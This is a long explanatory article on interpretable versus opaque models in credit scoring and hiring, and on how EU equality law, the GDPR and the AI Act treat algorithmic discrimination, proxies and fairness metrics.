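TabPFN-3 produced the most accurate ranking but underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right overall. A bank that compares each probability with a break-even threshold would lend too freely with TabPFN-3 unless it corrected the probabilities first. When the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% of the remaining loans were defaults, CatBoost's AUC dropped to 0.683, slightly below the 0.689 of logistic regression.

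Foundation models may become easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of such models so that each prediction is a visible weighted average of past outcomes. Their version performed as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A bank could then tell an applicant that the model relied mostly on, say, 40 earlier borrowers, 15 of whom defaulted. But the layers below still determine which borrowers count as similar. The bank also could not show the applicant those borrowers' files without revealing their finances.

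### Images, speech and free text

In the 2025 essay, Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those tasks. Whether a given photograph contains a chair doesn't vary, so models can improve until they are nearly always right. No model can predict loan defaults that accurately. Another reason is that a single pixel or sound sample means nothing on its own, so a short list of weights on such inputs would explain nothing even if it predicted well.

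This affects high-stakes decisions when software marks essays, assesses recorded interviews or reads CVs. An organisation that wants the accuracy of a large network must then rely on post-hoc explanations, with no readable model to check them against. A common method for images is a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the result. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph affected the result but not how the network used them. A map of a video interview could likewise highlight a candidate's face without revealing whether the network responded to a smile or to skin colour.

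Such explanations can still expose gross errors. Rudin describes a network that read X-rays partly by relying on the word "portable" printed on them, which indicated the type of equipment, not the illness. Even a rough explanation would have revealed this. Some researchers build image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples, and Rudin argues that these can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

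An employer screening CVs could use a language model to extract facts such as years of experience and languages spoken, then rank the candidates by those facts with a scorecard. The extraction would remain opaque, but candidates could check the extracted facts against their own CVs. The scorecard would ignore any other information in the CVs, so the employer would have to test whether this made its choices worse.

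### Short explanations and complete ones

A bank that keeps an opaque model faces a different trade-off, between an explanation short enough to understand and one complete enough to be faithful to the model. Suppose a model with 60 inputs scores an applicant 100 points below average, and the bank tells her the four inputs that lowered her score most, which together account for 45 points. The list is accurate but leaves out the other 55 points. One of the omitted inputs might be a *proxy* for ethnic origin, such as her postcode, that took five points off her score, enough to lose her the loan. If the bank listed all 60 inputs, she would probably not notice the postcode.

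This conflict remains even on data where simple models predict well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) attributes this to noise. Loan outcomes are partly random, so a simple model can differ from a complex one in many cases without predicting any worse. The complex model's outputs don't have this randomness, so any difference between them and a simple summary is an error in the summary. A bank may therefore find a five-line model that predicts defaults as well as its neural network does, even if five lines are too few to describe the network accurately.

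A formula can also match a model's outputs without describing how the model calculates them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear formula that included race, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so the formula could match its scores even if COMPAS does not use race. The effect of such correlations may still breach equality law, but the remedy would differ, because removing race would not change a program that never used it.

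The bank can meet the Court of Justice's requirement for a concise and true explanation by showing the applicant her points on a ten-input scorecard. If it uses an opaque model instead, it must decide what to leave out of the explanation.

### Must an opaque model prove its worth?

EU law does not ban opaque models, and the transparency duties in the AI Act and the GDPR do not prescribe a type of model. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be faithful to the model, but the Court of Justice has since required the explanation to be true.

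Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which could conflict with a duty to explain decisions. Providers must state in the instructions what that level is and how they measured it. The level need not be the highest possible, so a provider may accept a small loss of accuracy to get a readable model. But the Act also requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. A provider would find it hard to justify logistic regression on readability alone if other models made far fewer mistakes, especially if an EBM would have closed most of the gap.

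Rudin proposed two alternative rules that would go further than current law. The first would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The second would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends, as good practice, starting with a simple model and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance.

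The argument against such rules is that accuracy itself protects people. In the calculation above, if the bank uses TabPFN-3 instead of logistic regression, 611 more good payers get a loan without having to contest a refusal. An explanation helps only those who request it, understand it and succeed in contesting the decision. Better explanations would make up the difference only if more than one in five of the people logistic regression wrongly refused got the decision reversed. That is implausible because most of them have correct files and resemble people who default, so an explanation would not uncover a mistake.

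The argument is much weaker against a modern additive model such as an EBM. If the EBM performs like CatBoost, it wrongly refuses 115 more people than TabPFN-3, and reversing about one refusal in twenty would close the gap. The comparison also assumes that the data are correct. A readable model makes it easier to find a wrongly recorded missed payment or an input the bank has misunderstood for years. Correcting a misunderstood input helps every later applicant.

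Rudin's reporting duty seems the better of the two proposals. It would show whether the gap is 15 people or 600, which largely determines which side of the argument is right. A ban would need a legal definition of "equally well", and a difference of 0.002 in AUC could lead to years of litigation. But under a reporting duty, a company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to try hard with an interpretable alternative. It could compare its product with plain logistic regression and report a large gain. The duty would work better if the company had to test a strong additive model and let an outsider repeat the comparison.

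### Would applicants game a disclosed model?

Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that applicants who know how a model works will manipulate it. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, applicants raise it by becoming more creditworthy, for instance by paying bills on time, and the bank should welcome that.

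This works better for inputs that affect the risk itself than for inputs that are only correlated with it. Suppose a bank finds that people who apply at two in the morning default more often. Once applicants know this, they will apply at noon, and the input will lose its predictive value although nobody has become a safer borrower. The bank can drop such inputs and lose some accuracy, or keep them secret and penalise applicants who don't know about them. Dropping them is usually fairer, because well-informed applicants tend to find out anyway. Job applicants, for example, already fill their CVs with words they think screening software selects for.

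Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, where some applicants are trying to deceive the model and will study whatever the organisation publishes. But the explanations that EU law requires concern one applicant's data and reveal much less than the whole model. Many applicants could pool their explanations to reconstruct more of it, though knowing how the model uses an accurate record, such as a missed payment, would not help them evade the rule.

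## When does an automated decision discriminate under EU law?

An automated decision is *direct discrimination* if the organisation treats someone less favourably because of a *protected characteristic*, such as sex or ethnic origin. It is *indirect discrimination* if a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An organisation has almost no defence to direct discrimination. Neither kind requires an intention to discriminate.

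The AI Act adds no definition of discrimination. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases, among other duties, but a bank whose software meets all these requirements can still lose a discrimination case. Equality law also covers the handwritten points tables that fall outside the AI Act. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* points out that equality law applies to recruitment software in much the same way as to human recruiters.

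### Protected characteristics and the gaps between them

Four directives do most of the work, and each protects certain characteristics in certain fields.

| Law | Characteristics | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, training, education, social security, healthcare, and goods and services, including housing and credit |
| Directive 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
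| Directive 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services, including credit and insurance, but not education |
| Directive 2006/54 | Sex | Work, vocational training, pay and occupational pensions |
| Article 21 of the Charter | Any ground, including all of the above, language, social origin and property | Acts of the EU's institutions, and of member states when they apply EU law |

Only one of the four directives covers age and disability, and it is limited to work and training. It doesn't help a 70-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan because of her age, or a disabled person whom a benefits agency singles out for fraud checks. The Commission proposed a directive in 2008 to extend protection to these fields, but it needs every member state's agreement, and the governments deadlocked. The Charter covers age and disability, but a customer can seldom rely on it directly against a private bank.

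The Consumer Credit Directive has narrowed the gap for loans. Since 20 November 2026, national law must ensure that the conditions for getting consumer credit do not discriminate on any ground in Article 21, including age. Lenders may still set different conditions if objective criteria justify them. A lender could offer an 80-year-old a shorter repayment period, for example, but would have to be able to say why. Some countries had similar rules earlier. *Algorithmes* (2020), a report by the French rights ombudsman (the Défenseur des droits) with the data protection authority, says that French banks may consider age if they do so proportionately, but not sex or origin.

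Directive 2000/43 also does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. A parent whom the Dutch tax authorities scored as riskier for lacking Dutch citizenship would have to argue that this was discrimination by ethnic origin. The Court of Justice made such arguments harder in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish finance company had asked a Danish citizen for extra identification before a car loan because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court held that a country of birth does not by itself establish someone's ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

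A model can also sort people into groups that no law protects. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that such sorting can be unfair and still fall outside equality law if the groups do not correlate with a protected characteristic. Applicants who lose points for applying at two in the morning have no discrimination claim unless, for example, people from an ethnic minority are far more likely to apply at that hour.

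### Direct discrimination

Suppose a lender's model deducts points from men. A man who is refused a loan as a result has clearly received less favourable treatment. He must compare himself with a woman in a comparable situation, but she can be hypothetical, so rerunning his file with only his sex changed can supply the comparison. His sex must also have been a reason for the refusal. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues conclude in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that it must have had a significant influence but need not be the only or main reason.

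The lender cannot defend itself by proving that men default more often. The leading case on such statistics concerns insurance. Directive 2004/113 prohibited insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but Article 5(2) let member states permit different premiums where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium did so for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

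In *Test-Achats* (Case C‑236/09, 2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared invalid, from 21 December 2012, the exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices. The exemption had no time limit, so it could have allowed unequal prices indefinitely under a law meant to achieve equal treatment. The Court did not say that the insurers' statistics were wrong. Women do make fewer car insurance claims on average, but an insurer may not charge a careful driver more because he is a man.

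Insurers can still use facts that merely correlate with sex. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) accept a higher premium for a car with a large engine, even if more men than women drive one, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered a case about a credit-scoring model. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, had refused credit to a man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online, although he had no record of missed payments. Its model used his sex, first language, age and place of residence, and gave points according to how often people in each group had failed to pay. Women scored higher than men, and Swedish speakers higher than Finnish speakers. The lender would have accepted a woman or a Swedish speaker whose application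 was otherwise identical.

The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. It banned the practice and threatened the lender with a €100,000 fine if the practice continued. Finnish law prohibits discrimination by age and language in lending. The EU directives did not require this in 2018, but Directive 2004/113 would have covered the points based on sex.

The exceptions to the ban on direct discrimination are narrow. An employer may insist on a characteristic that a job genuinely requires, and member states may allow measures that compensate for past disadvantage. The widest exception is for age at work, where national law can let an employer justify direct discrimination by a legitimate aim.

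### Indirect discrimination and the accuracy defence

Now suppose that the lender removes sex from the model but deducts points for part-time work. If 40% of the women who apply work part-time and only 10% of the men do, the rule affects women four times as often. That is a particular disadvantage, and a woman who lost her loan this way does not have to show why the lender adopted the rule. The lender has to justify it:

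1. The rule must serve a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad loans is one, but cutting costs is usually not enough on its own.
2. The rule must be appropriate, so part-time workers must actually default more often.
3. The rule must be necessary. If a model with income and time in the job predicts defaults equally well without it, the lender should use that model.
4. The harm to women must not be out of proportion to what the lender gains.

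Many legal scholars expect organisations to pass this test easily. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) discusses law professor Philipp Hacker's argument that the prediction itself will often count as a legitimate aim. An accurate model will also usually predict better than people, so the organisation can argue that it has no equally effective alternative.

Kelly-Lyth replies that accuracy can be worth very little. In one of her examples, an employer trains a model on its past successes. The model favours people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, and these people are in fact promoted quickly. But the managers may prefer men, so the model may be good only at predicting whom biased managers will promote. She argues that courts could refuse to accept that as accuracy and ask the employer why slow speech matters for the job. Existing case law may not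 require such an explanation, but the directives allow courts to require one.

A lender that relies on accuracy to defend its model as necessary must compare it with more than human loan officers. Many models often predict loan defaults about equally well, so the lender should also have looked for an equally accurate one that does less harm to women. Kelly-Lyth thinks an employer must use a less biased system if it can reasonably get one that is equally accurate, and arguably must make reasonable efforts to remove bias from the one it has. The same point weakens the argument that a biased program is fairer than the managers it replaced.

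In the best-known European judgment on a ranking algorithm, the Tribunal of Bologna ruled on 31 December 2020 that Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against riders based on belief, which in Italian law includes trade union belief. Three trade unions had brought the case. Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked shifts through an app, and those with the best scores could choose first. A rider's score fell if they missed a booked shift or cancelled less than 24 hours before it. The reason made no difference, so riders lost points even if they were ill or on strike. There was little debate about the algorithm's accuracy. The tribunal ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 and publish the ruling, although the company had already stopped using the system.

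Deliveroo's apparently neutral rule generally treated absences the same, whatever the reason. *Counterfactual fairness*, a study of the case, notes that the system made exceptions when a rider had an accident at work or the app failed. The court concluded that Deliveroo could have considered other reasons but chose not to, which made it very hard to argue that the rule was necessary.

### The electricity meters in Dupnitsa

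A Bulgarian case about electricity meters is a good guide to how the law treats postcodes in a credit model. In 1999 and 2000 the power company CHEZ moved the meters in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, to pylons six to seven metres above the ground, but it placed them at 1.70 metres in other districts. CHEZ said people tampered with the meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, thought her bills were too high but could not read her meter to check.

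Nikolova challenged an electricity company's practice of placing meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she did not need to be Roma herself, because the law protects everyone who suffers from a measure based on ethnic origin. A loan applicant of any background could likewise challenge a model that penalised a postcode because most of its residents were Roma. The Court also chose a broad comparator, holding that all the company's customers in an urban area were in a comparable situation, whichever district they lived in, because they all needed to monitor their consumption.

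The practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Court left the Bulgarian judges to decide this but listed evidence that pointed towards direct discrimination. CHEZ had raised meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and in other cases it had said that Roma people did most of the tampering. It had also treated every resident as a potential thief for almost 25 years.

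If the Bulgarian court did not find direct discrimination, the practice was still indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. "Districts with a lot of tampering" is a neutral criterion, but it put mainly Roma people at a disadvantage, and the Court did not require that disadvantage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim, and high meters probably made tampering harder. But CHEZ had called the tampering "common knowledge" without proving it, and the Bulgarian equality body said other companies had returned their meters to normal height and used other methods.

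The Court thought the harm seemed disproportionate even if no other measure worked as well. The practice was insulting, and it kept people from checking their bills although most had done nothing wrong. That reasoning would make it harder for a lender to justify marking down a whole postcode because some residents defaulted. Before the national court gave judgment, CHEZ agreed to lower the meters, according to the Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

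### Can a proxy be direct discrimination?

A *proxy* is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without being one. Developers usually leave sex and ethnic origin out of their models, so most legal writers have treated the remaining bias as indirect discrimination, which organisations can try to justify. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) accepts that the rules on indirect discrimination are important, but argues that some bias in widely used systems is direct.

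Their argument has support in older cases about human decisions. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that an employer who rejects a woman because she is pregnant directly discriminates by sex, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. British judges reached a similar result about a swimming pool that gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Both criteria, pregnancy and pension age, were "inextricably linked" to sex.

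Weerts and colleagues, who include all three of those authors, turned this idea into a test for models. To meet it, a model must have an input, or a combination of inputs, that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic (*proxy capacity*), and must use it to someone's disadvantage (*proxy use*). For example, a photograph reveals a lot about skin colour, but a program that checks photographs does not necessarily use that information against anyone.

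Courts disagree about how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected characteristic for its use to be direct discrimination. British courts require that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic. The Court of Justice has been less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it said that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though someone wearing a large political badge would also break the rule. Weerts and colleagues suggest asking whether the person would have met the criterion but for the characteristic. Under this test, an employee who covers her head because she is Muslim could say that she would otherwise have complied with the ban.

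A combination of inputs can be a proxy for a protected characteristic even when no single input is. For example, if a school admitted only boys until 1990, young applicants who attended it may be of either sex, but those over a certain age are all men. A model that favours applicants who are both over that age and from that school could discriminate directly without the developer noticing.

The usual statistics can miss links between an input and a protected characteristic such as sex. Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and measured how much each input reveals about sex, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Family relationship scored highest, at only 0.271, because categories such as "unmarried" reveal much less than "husband" and "wife". Almost everyone recorded as "husband" was male and almost everyone recorded as "wife" was female,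 so a model that penalised wives would almost certainly discriminate directly.

The classification decides which defence the organisation has:

| Input that lowers the score | Likely classification | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Direct | Almost none |
| Pregnancy, or being a "wife" | Direct | Almost none |
| A degree from an all-women's college | Probably direct, because only women lose points | Almost none |
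| A postcode, chosen because most residents are Roma | Direct | Almost none |
| A postcode, chosen for its default rate, where most residents are Roma | Indirect | Legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |
| Part-time work | Indirect, if far more women than men work part-time | The same |

The hardest case lies between the two postcodes in the table. A model may learn to mark down a postcode without anyone at the bank having chosen it. The postcode might predict defaults only because the residents' ethnic origin does, perhaps because they face discrimination in the job market. If so, it would add nothing to the prediction once the model also had everyone's ethnic origin. The postcode then serves only as a proxy for ethnic origin, which is a good argument for calling the treatment direct discrimination. The Court of Justice has not decided such a case, and *CHEZ* does not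 settle it because that judgment focuses on the reasons for a measure.

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth are convincing about the close proxies in the upper half of the table. Their argument cannot extend to every correlated input. Almost any fact about a person correlates with some protected characteristic, so nothing would be left of indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues accept this limit and present their test as a guide to the clearest cases. Most bias in large models probably comes from many weak correlations, so its legality will depend on how strictly courts examine the justification.

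### Who has to prove what

Under all four directives, the affected person must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the organisation must then prove that there was none. Establishing those facts is difficult when a model is involved, because the right to an explanation covers only the person's own data. The woman in the loan example can use it to find out that her part-time job counted against her, but not how other women fared.

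In *Danfoss* (109/88), decided in 1989, the Court of Justice considered a Danish company that paid its staff supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Employees could not tell how it calculated them. A trade union showed that, among 157 workers, the men earned on average 6.85% more than the women. The Court held that if a pay system is wholly lacking in transparency and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise, no employee could have proved which supplement was responsible. *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, suggests that claimants could use *Danfoss* in the same way against an opaque algorithm.

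But the union in *Danfoss* had pay figures for both sexes, and a refused borrower has no such figures. Neither did the claimant in *Meister* (C-415/10), decided in 2012. Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia, applied twice for the same job at a German software company, which rejected her both times without an interview or reasons. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin and asked to see the file of the person the company had hired.

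The Court held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything among the facts that raise a presumption, along with its failure to dispute her qualifications or invite her to an interview. In *CHEZ*, the Court similarly let judges consider the company's failure to produce evidence of tampering.

Opacity can therefore help the claimant, but usually only in combination with other facts. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) takes the same approach to recruitment. It holds that a selection procedure that outsiders cannot understand or check counts towards a presumption of discrimination, which further facts can then establish. The EU has gone further on pay with the Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to apply from June 2026. An employer that fails to meet its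 pay disclosure duties under the directive must generally prove that it did not discriminate, even if the employee has no other evidence.

An organisation can also rebut the presumption. A Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam complained that exam software often failed to detect her face, so she had to sit with a lamp shining on it. In December 2022, the Dutch institute found enough evidence to presume racial discrimination. The university then had the software's records analysed, and in October 2023 the institute accepted that the problems were not due to her skin colour. It still found that the university had discriminated by handling her complaint carelessly.

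### Facebook's job advertisements

Outsiders could test Facebook's algorithm because anyone can buy an advertisement. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness posted real job advertisements in several countries, including France and the Netherlands, and recorded who saw them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Meta, which owns Facebook, does not let advertisers target job advertisements by sex. The difference therefore arose when its system, which learns from what users click on, chose who would see each advertisement.

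On 18 February 2025, the Dutch institute found that this was indirect sex discrimination. The figures were enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, which Meta did not rebut, even though they do not show why the algorithm favoured one sex. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, a statement by the complainants' lawyers, adds that the institute found that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. On this view, a company cannot avoid responsibility by saying that its algorithm merely learned from users.

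The French Défenseur des droits reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, after complaints from two women's organisations. It gave Meta three months to make the display of job advertisements non-discriminatory, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the finding, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body can force Meta to comply, so the complainants would have to go to court to compel it.

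Both bodies may have chosen the weaker claim. Meta acknowledged in the Dutch case that its algorithm can use data on users' sex, and the French decision says that the system treats users differently "because of their gender", which is close to the definition of direct discrimination. If a user's recorded sex significantly influenced which jobs Facebook showed them, Meta would have almost no defence under the reasoning in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, however accurately the system predicted who would click.

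## How is bias measured and corrected, and which measures fit the law?

A *fairness metric* is a number that compares a model's outcomes or errors between groups, such as the refusal rates of women and men. Researchers have proposed dozens, and a model that treats two groups equally by one common metric usually treats them unequally by another. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how to measure bias. That leaves the choice of metric to providers, standards bodies and the courts that interpret equality law. Since July 2026, more organisations have been allowed to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, but some ways of correcting it are probably illegal.

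### Three metrics that conflict

Suppose a bank's model flags applicants as likely to default, and the bank refuses everyone the model flags. Suppose also that someone could find out which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Each applicant is then a true positive (TP, flagged and would default), a false positive (FP, flagged but would repay), a false negative (FN, not flagged but would default) or a true negative (TN, not flagged and would repay). The three metrics are:

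- *Demographic parity*: the model flags the same share of each group, (TP + FP) / all.
- *Equal error rates*: each group has the same false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), and the same false negative rate, FNR = FN / (FN + TP).
- *Equal predictive value*: the same share of flagged people in each group would default. This share is the positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP).

A group's *base rate*, *p*, is the share of its members who would default. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

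| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 (*p* = 0.5) | 200 (*p* = 0.2) |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Flagged applicants default at the same rate in both groups, and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each. But a good payer in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B.

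A better algorithm would not remove this conflict unless it made no false positives at all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the reason from the definitions:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of *N* people, *Np* would default, and the model correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. There are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) good payers gives the formula for the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only *p* / (1 − *p*) can differ, so different base rates mean different false positive rates. Group A's rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and group B's is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

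The bank could instead aim for a false positive rate of 0.05 in both groups. If it still caught 400 defaulters in group A, it could wrongly flag only 25 good payers there, which would raise the PPV to 94%. A flag would then be stronger evidence against someone in group A than against someone in group B.

The formula came out of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black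 defendants.

The formula doesn't show which metric is fair, and it uses the recorded outcomes without correcting for bias in them. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the 51% partly reflects discrimination.

### How courts compare groups

EU judges have no fixed formula for deciding whether a rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. They decide case by case which groups to compare, how large the gap between them must be and which evidence counts. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) calls this approach "contextual equality". It argues that developers cannot build these decisions into software in advance because the decisions are political and moral choices that EU law deliberately leaves to the courts.

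Case law shows how much the answer depends on the choice of measure. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice considered a British rule that only people with two years in their job could claim unfair dismissal, a condition which 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court did not think that the women's share was considerably smaller. But by the same figures, the rule excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to lack the protection.

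In other cases the Court has rejected statistics from the wrong area, such as figures on part-time work in Berlin for a rule that covered all of Germany. It needed no statistics when a German rule favoured job applicants who had done military service, because only men had to serve.

In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said that the best approach was to compare the shares of men who do and do not meet a condition with the same shares for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the "gold standard" but show that the Court often ignores it and asks only whether most of the disadvantaged people belong to the protected group. That test works for women, who are about half the population, but not for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a rule harms all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white employees. The rule would pass the test because Black people are not a majority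 of those harmed.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose *conditional demographic disparity* as standard evidence for judges. The measure compares two shares among people who are alike in some relevant respect *R*:

- *D*(*R*) is the protected group's share of the people who were refused.
- *A*(*R*) is its share of the people who were accepted.

There is a disparity if *D*(*R*) is greater than *A*(*R*).

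Their example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. The table uses the public figures for six departments. Its last column shows the gap between *D* and *A* in percentage points.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | *D* − *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | −9.1 |
| B | 60% | 68% | −1.4 |
| C | 37% | 34% | +2.9 |
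| D | 33% | 35% | −2.0 |
| E | 28% | 24% | +4.5 |
| F | 6% | 7% | −4.7 |
| All six | 44% | 30% | +13.6 |

The combined figures for all departments show a large disparity against women. Within departments, the gaps are small and mostly favour women, with an average of −2 points when departments are weighted by their number of applicants. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

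This measure can be calculated from the decisions alone, whereas error rates require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a bank normally never finds out. Wachter and colleagues want judges to treat the result as evidence that does not decide the case by itself. They also warn that testing every possible combination of attributes would turn up some gaps by chance.

The main objection is that the result depends on the choice of *R*. If a lender deducts points for part-time work and someone compares only part-time women with part-time men, the disparity disappears, although the rule still causes more women than men to be refused loans. That comparison treats part-time work as an acceptable reason for refusing a loan, which is the question the judge has to decide. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) similarly criticises such metrics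 for making the moral assumptions behind them less visible.

The same work argues that no fixed threshold could replace the judge, and cites *YS v NK*, a case about a cut to large pensions that mostly affected men. The Advocate General thought this did not really disadvantage men, who had the large pensions only because they earned more and held more management posts. A company's statistics on its own decisions would not show those reasons.

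Each metric is still useful at some point in a discrimination case. Demographic parity measures differences in outcomes, which can raise a presumption of discrimination, as the audience figures did in the Dutch case about Facebook's job advertisements. Unequal error rates can do the same when the complaint is that software works badly for some people, as with the exam program that often failed to detect a Black student's face. Equal predictive value mostly helps the defendant, because it supports the argument that the score is accurate for everyone. Conditional figures help a judge test the justification after deciding what may count as *R*.

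Organisations can also choose the metric that makes them look best. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, calls this "fairness hacking" and notes that the AI Act does not define bias. For example, a provider that reports only equal predictive value leaves out the figures a refused applicant would most want to see.

### The AI Act's duty to look for bias

Article 10(2) of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (point f), and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases (point g). Neither point specifies how much examination or mitigation is enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists as open questions which biases in data produce discriminatory models and what evidence would show that a provider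 has made sufficient efforts.

A provider cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so a bank can usually test for sex and age bias with the data it has. But ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation are among the GDPR's *special categories*, which organisations may use only if an exception applies. Wachter and colleagues trace this caution partly to the Second World War, which showed how such records can be misused. A bank may therefore be liable for ethnic discrimination that it has no data to detect.

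The European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The article provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Its predecessor, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences.

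Using the data must be *strictly necessary* to detect and correct the kinds of bias listed in Article 10(2)(f). The organisation must also meet all of these conditions, on top of the GDPR's own rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including *pseudonymisation*, which means replacing names with codes.
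- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

An employer can use invented CVs to test whether a CV-screening program reacts to foreign-sounding names, so real data on ethnic origin would not be strictly necessary. A bank that suspects its model disadvantages Roma applicants through their postcodes has a better case for using such data, because invented applications do not show where Roma applicants live.

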